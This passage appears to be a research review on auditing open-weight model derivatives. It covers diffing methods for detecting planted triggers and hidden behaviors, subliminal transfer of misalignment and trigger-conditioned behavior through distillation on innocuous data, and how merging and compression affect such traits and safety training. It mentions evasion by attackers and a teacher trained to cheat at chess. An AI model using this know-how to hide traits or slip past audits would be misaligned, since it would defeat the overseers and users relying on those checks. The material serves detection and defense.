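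Some of the features also worked in the base model. Strengthening the main feature from a misaligned fine-tune made the base model misaligned. This agrees with the earlier evidence that fine-tuning activates personas the model already has.

These results are not fully independent of the ADL results, because the ten organisms come from the same four narrow types. By default, the training data also included any available fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor usually lacks. The paper reports that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. A grader that saw only the features' top examples and the answers produced by steering with them did about as well as ADL's agent on false facts and misalignment, but worse on the love of cats. The main advantage over ADL is that the method gives an auditor a specific feature to test and suppress.

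### Agents that compare answers

A diffing agent needs only the two models' answers, whereas all of the methods above require internals or logits. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built one in 2026 by instructing a language model to look for systematic differences between model A and model B. In each of up to ten turns, the agent chooses prompts and requests up to five answers per prompt from both models. By default, it assumes that the models are identical, and it may report that it found no difference. The team ran it 50 times on each pair of models, with a different opening prompt each time.

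When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference. The team then gave one model a hidden conditional instruction, such as to reply in French if the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent usually identified the behavior better than its trigger. In the French example it got both nearly right, reporting that the model switched to English at about 180 characters. But when the trigger was a spelling error, which none of the 50 opening prompts contained, one run reported only an irrelevant difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?"

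Comparing with the original model helped most when the behavior was subtle. One altered model changed its Python indentation when the prompt mentioned an animal. The diffing agent noticed the change in indentation but not that animals triggered it. An agent that could see only the altered model reported instead that the model named nearly all dogs and cats "Barnaby". That may well be true, but without the original model the agent couldn't tell whether the habit was new.

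The most informative failure involved a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman, for example when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. The agent did not report this assumption. It found several other differences from the original model, and those the team checked seemed real. The fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers with less formatting and was less likely to mention that it was an AI.

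*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports the same failure for two other methods, one of them based on an SAE. The hidden assumption rarely affected answers to the 1,000 user prompts tested, and the methods found only side effects of fine-tuning.

The DeepMind team blames the model organism, because its training caused side effects that were more noticeable than the intended behavior. A diffing agent is good at finding the most noticeable change, which may not be the dangerous one. But an auditor of public models would face the same problem, because most real fine-tunes also change style, length and formatting.

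### Audits against a clean reference

Behaviors that appear only after a trigger are harder to find. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the steps shared by several methods that look for them. These methods compute the difference between the suspect model and a reference model, extract a few directions from that difference at each layer, and turn each direction into a ranked list of tokens. The reference is often the public base, but comparing with the base alone can't show which differences are suspicious, since every fine-tune differs from its base.

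*SilentCall* (2026) compares the suspect model with both its base and a harmless fine-tune. For each weight matrix, it measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the base and fine-tuned weights. At both model sizes tested, the model with the planted behavior had moved farther from the base than a model trained in the same way on only the harmless part of the data. A developer could build such a control for its own model, but a hub that receives an upload from a stranger usually can't because it doesn't know the training recipe.

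Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses several clean fine-tunes that don't need to share the suspect's task. If $\Delta W$ is the change in a weight matrix and $x_k$ is the typical input to that matrix when the current token is k, then

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert$$

measures how strongly the change responds to that token. The raw scores are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base have scores that correlate at 0.78. Khilar therefore expresses each token's score in standard deviations from its average in comparisons among clean fine-tunes:

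$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu_{\text{clean}}(k)}{s_{\text{clean}}(k)}$$

In all 14 ordinary test cases on two small models, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger. The comparison doesn't require running the suspect model, which is an advantage if that model may be dangerous.

The evidence comes from one synthetic task and models of at most 0.5 billion parameters. An attacker who knows the method can evade it. Harmless differences in training can also cause false alarms in the version that only decides whether a trigger exists. That version flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a different learning rate from the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false alarms.

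An auditor who lacks a suspect model's exact base can train a reference model to use instead. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The reference model learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but gets no examples of the hidden one. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of other prompts and look for groups where the activations still differ.

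One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, so an auditor could notice the topic without guessing the trigger. For 11 of 12 suspect models, at least one related group of prompts was among the ten highest-scoring.

That rate is probably too optimistic, because the researchers wrote a few of the groups to be close to the triggers. A random string of characters used as a trigger has no related topics that could reveal it. The signal was also weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models than for planted triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that finding nothing does not prove that a model has no hidden behavior.

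### The cost of checking every derivative

The last column of this table gives rough estimates for a model with about 8 billion parameters, based on the workloads in the papers.

| Method | Work for each derivative | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| ADL | 50,000 tokens through each model, about 1,500 short steered answers, one agent session | several GPU-minutes plus the agent |
| Diffing agents | up to 2,500 answers from each model at one prompt per turn | GPU-minutes plus about $30 for the agent |
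| Activation-matched fine-tuning | a short fine-tuning run on 10,000 prompts | up to one GPU-hour |
| Delta-Crosscoder | 200 million training tokens, 100,000 answers from each model | tens of GPU-hours |

The $30 figure is based on the assumptions that answers are 500 tokens long, the agent rereads the conversation at every turn, and a million tokens cost $2. The crosscoder estimate is based on Khilar's figure for crosscoders in general.

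Running ADL on all 170,000 models built on Qwen would take about 14,000 GPU-hours, at five GPU-minutes per model. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $35,000, excluding the agents. Diffing agents would cost about $5 million, and crosscoders would cost about $8.5 million at 20 GPU-hours per model. A large company could afford any of these.

The work Khilar's method requires depends mostly on the number of base models. Preparing each one takes under 15 GPU-minutes, plus at least six clean fine-tunes. Alibaba's 460 open Qwen models would need at least about 2,800 clean fine-tunes, far fewer than the number of models derived from them. It is unknown whether the method works on the larger Qwen models.

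Access to the right models is therefore a bigger obstacle to screening than compute. All of these methods need a suitable reference, and many uploads don't name their parent. If a derivative is available only through an API, its weights can't be compared, so diffing agents are the main option, provided the base is also available.

Investigating false alarms would probably take more work than the screening. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models, screening 170,000 derivatives would produce about 1,700 false alarms for people to investigate. Kocher and colleagues cite auditing exercises in which some teams failed to find a model's hidden objective after tens of researcher-hours. At 20 hours per model, investigating all the false alarms would take 34,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work for one person.

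## How distillation passes hidden traits between models with a shared base

Inspecting a derivative's fine-tuning data, which may seem easier than comparing its internals with those of its base, can fail if another model wrote the data. In distillation, a student model can pick up traits of its teacher that the teacher's outputs never mention. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning. Their paper, published in Nature in April 2026, is the source of the result mentioned earlier that numbers from a misaligned model can make another model misaligned.

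The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Give a teacher a trait, for example with a system prompt that says it loves owls.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt. The student starts from the same model as the teacher.
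5. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was both teacher and student, the student named the owl over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without this training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. As a control, Cloud and colleagues trained another student on numbers that GPT-4.1 nano generated without the system prompt. Graphcore Research's review of the study, *Subliminal Learning*, concludes that training on arbitrary numbers can't explain the effect. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. For the misaligned teacher, the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, but the student still gave harmful answers, Nature Asia reports.

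*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) notes that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base.

Reading the data doesn't reveal the trait. Cloud and colleagues found that language models could not infer the animal from the numbers. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate a biased teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

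### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, imitating a teacher on any data at all can't move a student away from that teacher. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which both models start, and $\theta_0 + d$ the teacher's weights after it acquired a trait, where d is small. Let f(θ) be the model's outputs on the training prompts, and let J be the matrix of output sensitivities, which lists how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs are then

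$$f(\theta_0 + d) \approx f(\theta_0) + Jd$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and reduces its squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta_0 + d)\rVert^2$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes its weights by

$$s = \eta J^\top J d$$

The inner product of this step with d shows whether the student moved in the teacher's direction:

$$d^\top s = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

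A squared length can't be negative, so to this approximation the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for these prompts.

If the teacher acquired the trait through a small gradient step d that lowered some loss, d points in the direction in which that loss falls fastest. Any small step with a positive inner product with d also lowers that loss. A student can therefore become fonder of owls by imitating the teacher's numbers, because the weight changes that affected the teacher's answers about owls also slightly affected its numbers.

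Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with sensitivities 1 and 2, and the teacher's weights change by d = (−3, 2). The teacher's output rises by −3 + 4 = 1. Training the student to match that output changes its weights in proportion to (1, 2). The inner product of (1, 2) with d is also 1, and because it is positive, the student moves toward the teacher overall, even though its first weight increases while the teacher's decreased.

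A student that starts from different weights has different sensitivities, and the gap between its outputs and the teacher's is no longer Jd. The inner product can then be positive or negative, so the guarantee fails.

### What happens in real training

Real training departs from these assumptions. Most developers use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so in the example it would be proportional to (1, 1). That step's inner product with d is −1, so the student would move away from the teacher. Students also usually learn from filtered samples of text rather than the teacher's full outputs.

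The teacher's trait often comes from a system prompt, which doesn't change the weights. In that case d is zero, and the theorem applies only if the prompt has much the same effect as a small change to the weights.

Training also takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem is a local result, so it doesn't guarantee that later steps keep moving the student toward the teacher. A larger change in the teacher makes the signal stronger at first, but the student may then recover a smaller share of that change.

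*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested this on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The student imitated only extra outputs of the teacher, not its digit predictions, yet learned to classify digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The imitation gradient pointed toward better digit recognition on 78% of steps, but its average cosine similarity with the digit-recognition gradient was only 0.0075. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) suggests this works because the never-negative term is present at every step, while the other terms behave like noise and tend to cancel.

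Language models show a similar pattern. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each training example by its preference gap:

$$G = \log P_{\text{trait}} - \operatorname{mean}_k\big(\log P_k\big)$$

Here $P_{\text{trait}}$ is the probability of the response under the teacher's biased system prompt, and $P_k$ is its probability under the k-th of several neutral prompts. A positive gap means the biased prompt makes the response more likely. For the teacher's own responses, the average gap is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative.

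A single example's gap correlated only weakly, at 0.05 to 0.27, with how far one training step on that example moved the student along the trait's direction. When Liu and colleagues sorted examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group, the correlation after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. The increase is partly statistical, because averaging over groups removes noise and each correlation has only ten data points. The increase still supports the idea that transfer comes from many small shifts in the same direction, which would explain why inspecting individual examples doesn't help.

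### How easily the effect disappears

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to other traits, tasks and models. Their largest effects were for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, a Qwen student gave his name in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Gemma3-4B showed a smaller effect, and Ministral-8B showed almost none for any trait. Qwen students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Lists of chess moves also transmitted traits, though less strongly than numbers.

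A small change to the evaluation can hide the effect. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, using Qwen's default system prompt. When tested with the same prompt, the best student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers. With an empty system prompt, the rate fell to 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

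LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, keeps the rank of an update low. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at medium ranks and absent when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attribute the peak at medium ranks to poorly chosen learning rates. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

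Full fine-tuning can also transmit a trait, though Feng and colleagues found that it needs far more data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model. Feng and colleagues reported results for the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to what a typical developer would see. But low-rank adapters are a popular way to make derivatives because they take little compute, so the conditions that favor transfer are common.

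*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) cites studies by Schrodi and colleagues and by Brockers and colleagues as further evidence that the effect is brittle. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to a few "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. According to Nief and colleagues, excluding these tokens from training eliminates the effect. Brockers and colleagues linked transfer in a toy network to compatible output layers.

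The brittleness of this transfer is only partly reassuring, because whether it fails may depend on the training method. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports almost no effect in two Llama 3 models trained with the standard recipe. When the researchers trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, both models acquired their teachers' preferences. Ministral's apparent immunity may therefore not hold under other fine-tuning methods.

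### What the student learns

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student mostly learns a single direction in activation space. They found that the average change in the teacher's activations caused by its system prompt was closely aligned with the average change in the student's activations caused by fine-tuning. Adding the student's direction to the original model's activations produced much of the preference, and resetting the student's activations along that direction removed more than half of it.

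This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared how well the teacher's direction steered the original model with how often the trained student named the animal. The rank correlation in Qwen was 0.75, and the four animals whose directions had no steering effect did not transfer. A developer could run this check before distilling, but only for traits that someone has thought of.

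A single direction doesn't fully explain how traits pass between models. Dubiński and colleagues tested more complicated traits in Qwen models, with each teacher and student built from the same base model.

| What the teacher had learned | Student's training data | Comparison | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| to predict the outputs of a random neural network | word lists and answers to general instructions | R² of 0.27 for a linear formula | R² of 0.38 |
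| to count letters | answers to general instructions | 27.3% correct before training | 59.8% correct |
| to answer in French if the prompt has a female name | number sequences | 0.0% French for male names | 23.5% French for female names |
| to cheat in a chess game | number sequences | 10.9% of games before training | 58.3% of games |

The best steering vector found raised letter counting to only 48.8%. On the random network, steering matched the student on inputs within the training range but did much worse outside it.

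The French result matters most for audits. The numbers contained neither names nor French, yet the student partly acquired both the behavior and its trigger. If a teacher has a harmful behavior that appears only after a rare phrase, its student may inherit it, and ordinary tests of either model would probably miss it. However, except for letter counting, the students in the table learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest next tokens, which contain much more information than text. On the random network, a student that learned from text alone picked up the answer format but no skill.

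Traits can also change as they pass from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers preferences for colors, cities or animals and measured how much the student's probability rose for each of 30 possible answers. A teacher with a preference for emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait. Testing a student only for the teacher's exact trait can therefore underestimate what it has inherited.

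### Teachers with a different base

Tang and colleagues measured how much two models need to have in common for a trait to pass between them. They used models from the OLMo family and Pythia models with 160 million parameters, which exist in versions with different random initial weights and different orders of the same training data. In the table, a student counts as affected if its probability of naming the teacher's animal was higher than that of every control student. The gain is the rise in that probability over the control.

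| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median gain among them, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| one Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these shares are well above chance, so a shared base is not necessary, but the effect is far stronger with one. Sharing only the random weights from before pretraining helps much less, and among OLMo models it made no clear difference. Two fine-tunes of one base share all of its pretraining, so they are closest to the first row.

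Hu and colleagues note that traits can also pass between models with different bases when the teacher answers a broad range of prompts. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that these answers retain subtle traces of the trait's meaning.

Blank and colleagues attribute the importance of a shared base to how models represent concepts. Adding an "owl" direction to a model also changes the numbers it generates, in ways specific to that model. A student with the same internal directions can reproduce those numbers by learning the owl direction, but learning its own owl direction doesn't help a different model do so. In their tests, steering OLMo with its own trait directions made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same traits.

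Probes and steering vectors carry over to a model's descendants because the descendants keep similar internal directions. This similarity also lets a trait pass between them through data that look harmless. Tsatsos's probes still worked on reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, but R1 has a different base from those models, so this kind of transfer was probably weak there. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a base model on text from its own chat version, a common way to get cheap training data.

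### Chains of students

A student model can become the teacher of the next student, and Vo, Nguyen and colleagues followed such chains for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They began by fine-tuning three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the first teachers to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

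With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls either, but its activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction on all 20 test prompts. When Vo and colleagues added each tenth-generation student's average shift to the original model, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even with the empty system prompt. So a behavioral test under the wrong system prompt can miss a trait that is still present inside the model.

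These chains were favorable cases. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because most of their answers passed the numbers-only filter. Among eight teachers made with the same recipe, the share of answers that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a chain whose teacher mostly wrote words, the filter left little training data and the trait disappeared.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

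Some defenses work only if the developer already knows which trait to look for, which leaves the harder problem of traits nobody suspects. For example, Liu and colleagues penalized movement along a known trait direction during training, which reduced malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

Hu and colleagues recover the trait from the data. Their method relies on the fact that the teacher's system prompt $s^*$ is the one that best predicts the teacher's answers. If the original model predicts those answers y to prompts x under some other system prompt s, its expected loss is

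$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\big]$$

The first term, the entropy of the teacher's answers, doesn't depend on s. The second is zero when s is the teacher's prompt. An auditor can therefore search for the prompt with the lowest loss. Searching over words directly works badly, so the method, SALVE, first learns 128 vectors to replace the system prompt. It then has the model put these vectors into words and builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest loss.

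Of the 20 prompts SALVE recovered from Qwen's number sequences, 18 contained the right animal. SALVE also identified the animal from data that had barely changed the Llama students, so a student that seems unaffected doesn't show that the data are clean. SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a learned steering vector, which is closer to the case of a fine-tuned teacher with an unknown problem.

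Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in weight changes instead. One teacher writes data for several unrelated tasks, and each dataset fine-tunes a separate copy of the base. The trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills differ between tasks. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and S is the matrix of its variation across tasks, the estimated trait direction is proportional to

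$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

The inverse of S shrinks directions that vary a lot between tasks. Removing the estimated direction from a student eliminated its animal preference without harming its task performance. Pushing the weights far along that direction made the student mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, so an auditor can identify the trait without having to guess it first.

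The method returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so someone has to check what that direction does. Egan and colleagues tested the method only on animal preferences in one Qwen model with rank-8 adapters. They have not tried it on behaviors with a trigger, which may not affect the weights consistently across tasks. The auditor also needs either several datasets from the teacher or access to the teacher itself.

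The comparison methods from the previous section may also help. Hu and colleagues cite evidence from Minder and colleagues that a subliminally learned trait is clearly visible in the difference between the student's activations and the base model's.

Filtering a dataset can remove every mention of a trait and still leave the trait's effect on the student intact. A developer who distills from a model with the same base should therefore audit the teacher, then test the student with the system prompts it will have in use. Outsiders often can't identify the teacher to audit it, because Hugging Face's field for a model's parent lists the source of its weights, not the model that generated its training data.

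## What merging, quantization and pruning keep and change

Fine-tuning and distillation train the new model on data, but many public derivatives are made only by quantizing, pruning or merging existing models, so no new training data could introduce a trait. An audit of the original largely applies to a lightly quantized copy, but much less so to a heavily compressed copy or a merge.

### Rounding and removing weights

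Quantization moves each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid. In the simplest method, round-to-nearest, the largest weight in a group determines the step size s of the grid:

$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat w = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

where b is the number of bits per weight. If the largest weight is 0.70, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and about 0.0055 at 8 bits. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step.

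Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. A neuron's output is the sum of each weight times its input, so a method called Wanda also takes the inputs into account. It multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, then removes the weights with the lowest products.

| Version | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.70, −0.32, 0.04, 0.18 | 1.30 |
| rounded to 4 bits | 0.70, −0.30, 0.00, 0.20 | 0.95 |
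| half removed by magnitude | 0.70, −0.32, 0, 0 | 0.54 |
| half removed by Wanda | 0.70, 0, 0.04, 0 | 1.10 |

Wanda keeps the tiny third weight because its input is large, and so stays closer to the original output.

### Sparse autoencoders on pruned models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model often still works on chat models. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* tested whether SAEs also work on compressed models by applying Google's SAEs for two Gemma models to pruned copies and measuring the share of activation variance that the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

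| Model | Unpruned | Wanda, 30% removed | Wanda, 50% | Magnitude, 30% | Magnitude, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.267 | 0.283 | 0.373 | 0.369 | 0.533 |

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Gemma 2 2B left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained before any pruning, so nearly all of the 0.283 error comes from the SAE. Pruning 50% of the weights with Wanda increased the error by about 0.11 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.013 in Gemma 3 1B.

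The pruned Gemma 3 model barely worked, even though its reconstruction result looks excellent. Its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss, rose from 64 to 34,020 at 50% Wanda pruning. An SAE can evidently reconstruct the activations of a model that can no longer predict text. Pruning may make activations easier to reconstruct. When the researchers trained a new SAE on each version of Gemma 3, the fraction of variance the SAEs missed fell from 0.367 without pruning to 0.241 after Wanda removed 60% of the weights.

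Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of Gemma 2 2B. They then compared a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original model with a new one trained on the pruned model. In the residual stream, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. In the output of an MLP block, the original explained 63.1% and the new one 75.0%. But retraining an SAE doesn't always make it more useful, because the new SAE was worse at separating concepts in the MLP output. One test checked whether a city's country could be changed through the SAE's features without changing the city's other attributes. The original SAE scored 0.55 and the new one 0.19.

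Both studies examined the residual stream at layer 12 of the same model with the same pruning method, yet one found 37% of the variance missing and the other 13%. These scores depend heavily on the SAE, text and settings, so they are only comparable within a study.

### Features that quantization blurs

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tests whether individual features survive quantization. Duan ran the original and quantized versions of Gemma 2 2B on the same 500,000 tokens, passed both sets of activations through one fixed SAE, and correlated each feature's activity in the two versions. A feature counts as surviving if the correlation is above 0.9.

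| Bits per weight | Features that survive | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved although almost a fifth of the features no longer matched. A developer who checks only perplexity would miss the change in features. But the improvement is doubtful, because the unrounded model had a perplexity of 459, or 46 with a longer context. In the pruning study, the smaller Llama 3.2 1B scored 17.7 on the same dataset, so something in Duan's setup probably made Gemma perform badly.

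The survival rates also depend on the cutoff. In a smaller model at 6 bits, 62% of features survived at a cutoff of 0.9 and 80% at 0.8. Most features that failed at 6 bits were still fairly well correlated with their originals. Round-to-nearest is cruder than the methods behind many public 4-bit models, so the 12.4% survival rate is probably too low for those models.

By studying only the original model, researchers can predict which features may not survive compression. In Gemma, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak activation survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Someone who relies on a feature, such as one linked to deception, could check its peak activation before trusting it in a compressed copy.

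Frequently active features were more fragile than rare ones. The pruning study reports the same pattern, but its evidence is weaker because it matched features between separate SAEs trained on the original and pruned models. If both SAEs started from the same random weights, as the study's use of a single reference seed suggests, rare features may have matched only because training barely changed them. Duan avoided this problem by using a fixed SAE.

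### Whether the mechanisms survive

Strong directions seem to survive quantization much better than individual features. In the tests on quantized models described earlier, probes failed only 1–3% of the time. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared the refusal directions of two Llama chat models before and after compression. The cosine similarity was at least 0.99 after quantization but only 0.34 to 0.90 after pruning.

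The pruning figures probably overstate how far the direction moved. For each model, the researchers chose the direction that controlled refusal best, and in most pruned models it came from a different layer or token position than in the original. In the one pruned model where the layer and token position stayed the same, the similarity between the original and pruned directions was 0.90.

There is also evidence about how quantization affects whole mechanisms. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B recalls facts before and after quantization with GPTQ, a more careful rounding method. They selected facts that the original model knew and the 4-bit copy got wrong. Replacing the copy's early-layer state at the last token of the subject's name with the original's restored much of the correct answer's probability, so the later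 layers could still use the information. The 4-bit model also depended on the same positions and layers as the original.

In the 2-bit model, the same replacement had almost no effect. The 2-bit model and the original shared hardly any of their most active 1% of MLP neurons. An account of where the original model recalls facts therefore still describes the 4-bit copy well, but not the 2-bit copy, which had stopped giving correct answers anyway.

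These findings are compatible with the low survival rate that Duan reported at 4 bits. The two studies used different rounding methods and models, and a mechanism that combines many features can still work despite noise that makes each weak feature unreliable.

### Adding task vectors

Merging usually combines fine-tunes of the same base. A task vector is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights:

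$$\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_0$$

where $\theta_0$ is the base and $\theta_A$ the fine-tune. A merge adds scaled task vectors to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda_A \tau_A + \lambda_B \tau_B$$

Suppose the base has the weights (0.5, −0.2), model A has (0.7, −0.2) and model B has (0.4, 0.1). The task vectors are (0.2, 0) and (−0.1, 0.3). With both λ at 0.5, the merged weights are (0.55, −0.05), which is the average of A and B.

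In the first weight, the two changes partly cancel. A method called TIES is meant to prevent this. It drops small changes, chooses the dominant sign for each weight and averages only the changes with that sign. Here it would keep A's +0.2 and ignore B's −0.1. Another method, DARE, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

According to *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), public sites host tens of thousands of merged models. Many developers merge models to add a skill such as mathematics to a chat model. The paper cites a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, who found that merging naively makes the chat model less safe.

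Merging can also restore safety. *BYOL* (2026), a project that adds languages such as Chichewa to Gemma 3, reports that its fine-tuned models did worse than Gemma's chat version on tests of bias and toxicity, but closely matched it after merging.

### Which traits survive a merge

The best evidence on unwanted traits comes from *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026). They used adapters trained on bad medical or risky financial advice, which make a chat model broadly misaligned. They merged the two kinds with each other, and each kind with a harmless adapter scaled to the same size. The table gives the share of broad misalignment that remained. When both parents were misaligned, 100% means the weighted average of their rates.

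| Model and partner | 10% partner | 30% partner | 50% partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | 78% | 37% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner | 77% | 19% | 0% |

In a merged model, a trait that both parents share survives almost completely, even though they learned it from different data. If only one parent has the trait, it fades faster than that parent's share of the mix shrinks. For example, an equal mix keeps half of the misaligned parent's task vector but loses the broad misalignment.

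The narrow behavior the adapter was trained for lasts longer than the broad misalignment. With 40% of the harmless adapter in Qwen, the medical model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad answers to medical questions. The gap was statistically significant in 22 of 28 comparisons and never significantly reversed. An auditor who tests a merge only with general questions could therefore pass a model that still gives dangerous medical advice.

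Zhou and Rodolà also tested an ability that both parents mostly lacked. They used activation oracles, which are adapters trained to answer questions about a model's internal activations. An oracle trained on two tasks together extracted a secret word that another model was hiding, succeeding in 23.7% of cases. Oracles trained on only one of the tasks succeeded in at most 9.5%, and merges of those oracles in at most 12.6%. This is mild evidence that merging rarely creates abilities that depend on joint training, but it covers only one ability. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists unsafe behaviors absent from all parents as a risk of merging.

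A merged model's internals are also not always a blend of its parents'. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B with versions specialized in mathematics or code. The merged models scored between their parents on most benchmarks, but probes for word and sentence structure often did better on the merged model than on either parent.

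### How safety training is lost in a merge

Merging models with equal weights doesn't give them equal influence on the result. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two safety models from the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. One rated the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale with 77% accuracy, and the other refused 88% of jailbreak attempts. When the two were merged with equal weights, using four different methods, the refusal rate stayed at 81–85%, but accuracy on the harm scale fell to 12.9% or less.

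The task vector for refusal was four to five times as long in every layer, so it dominated the merge. Its training set was also about 29 times as large. When the researchers cut that set to the same size, the best merge still reached only 20% accuracy, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

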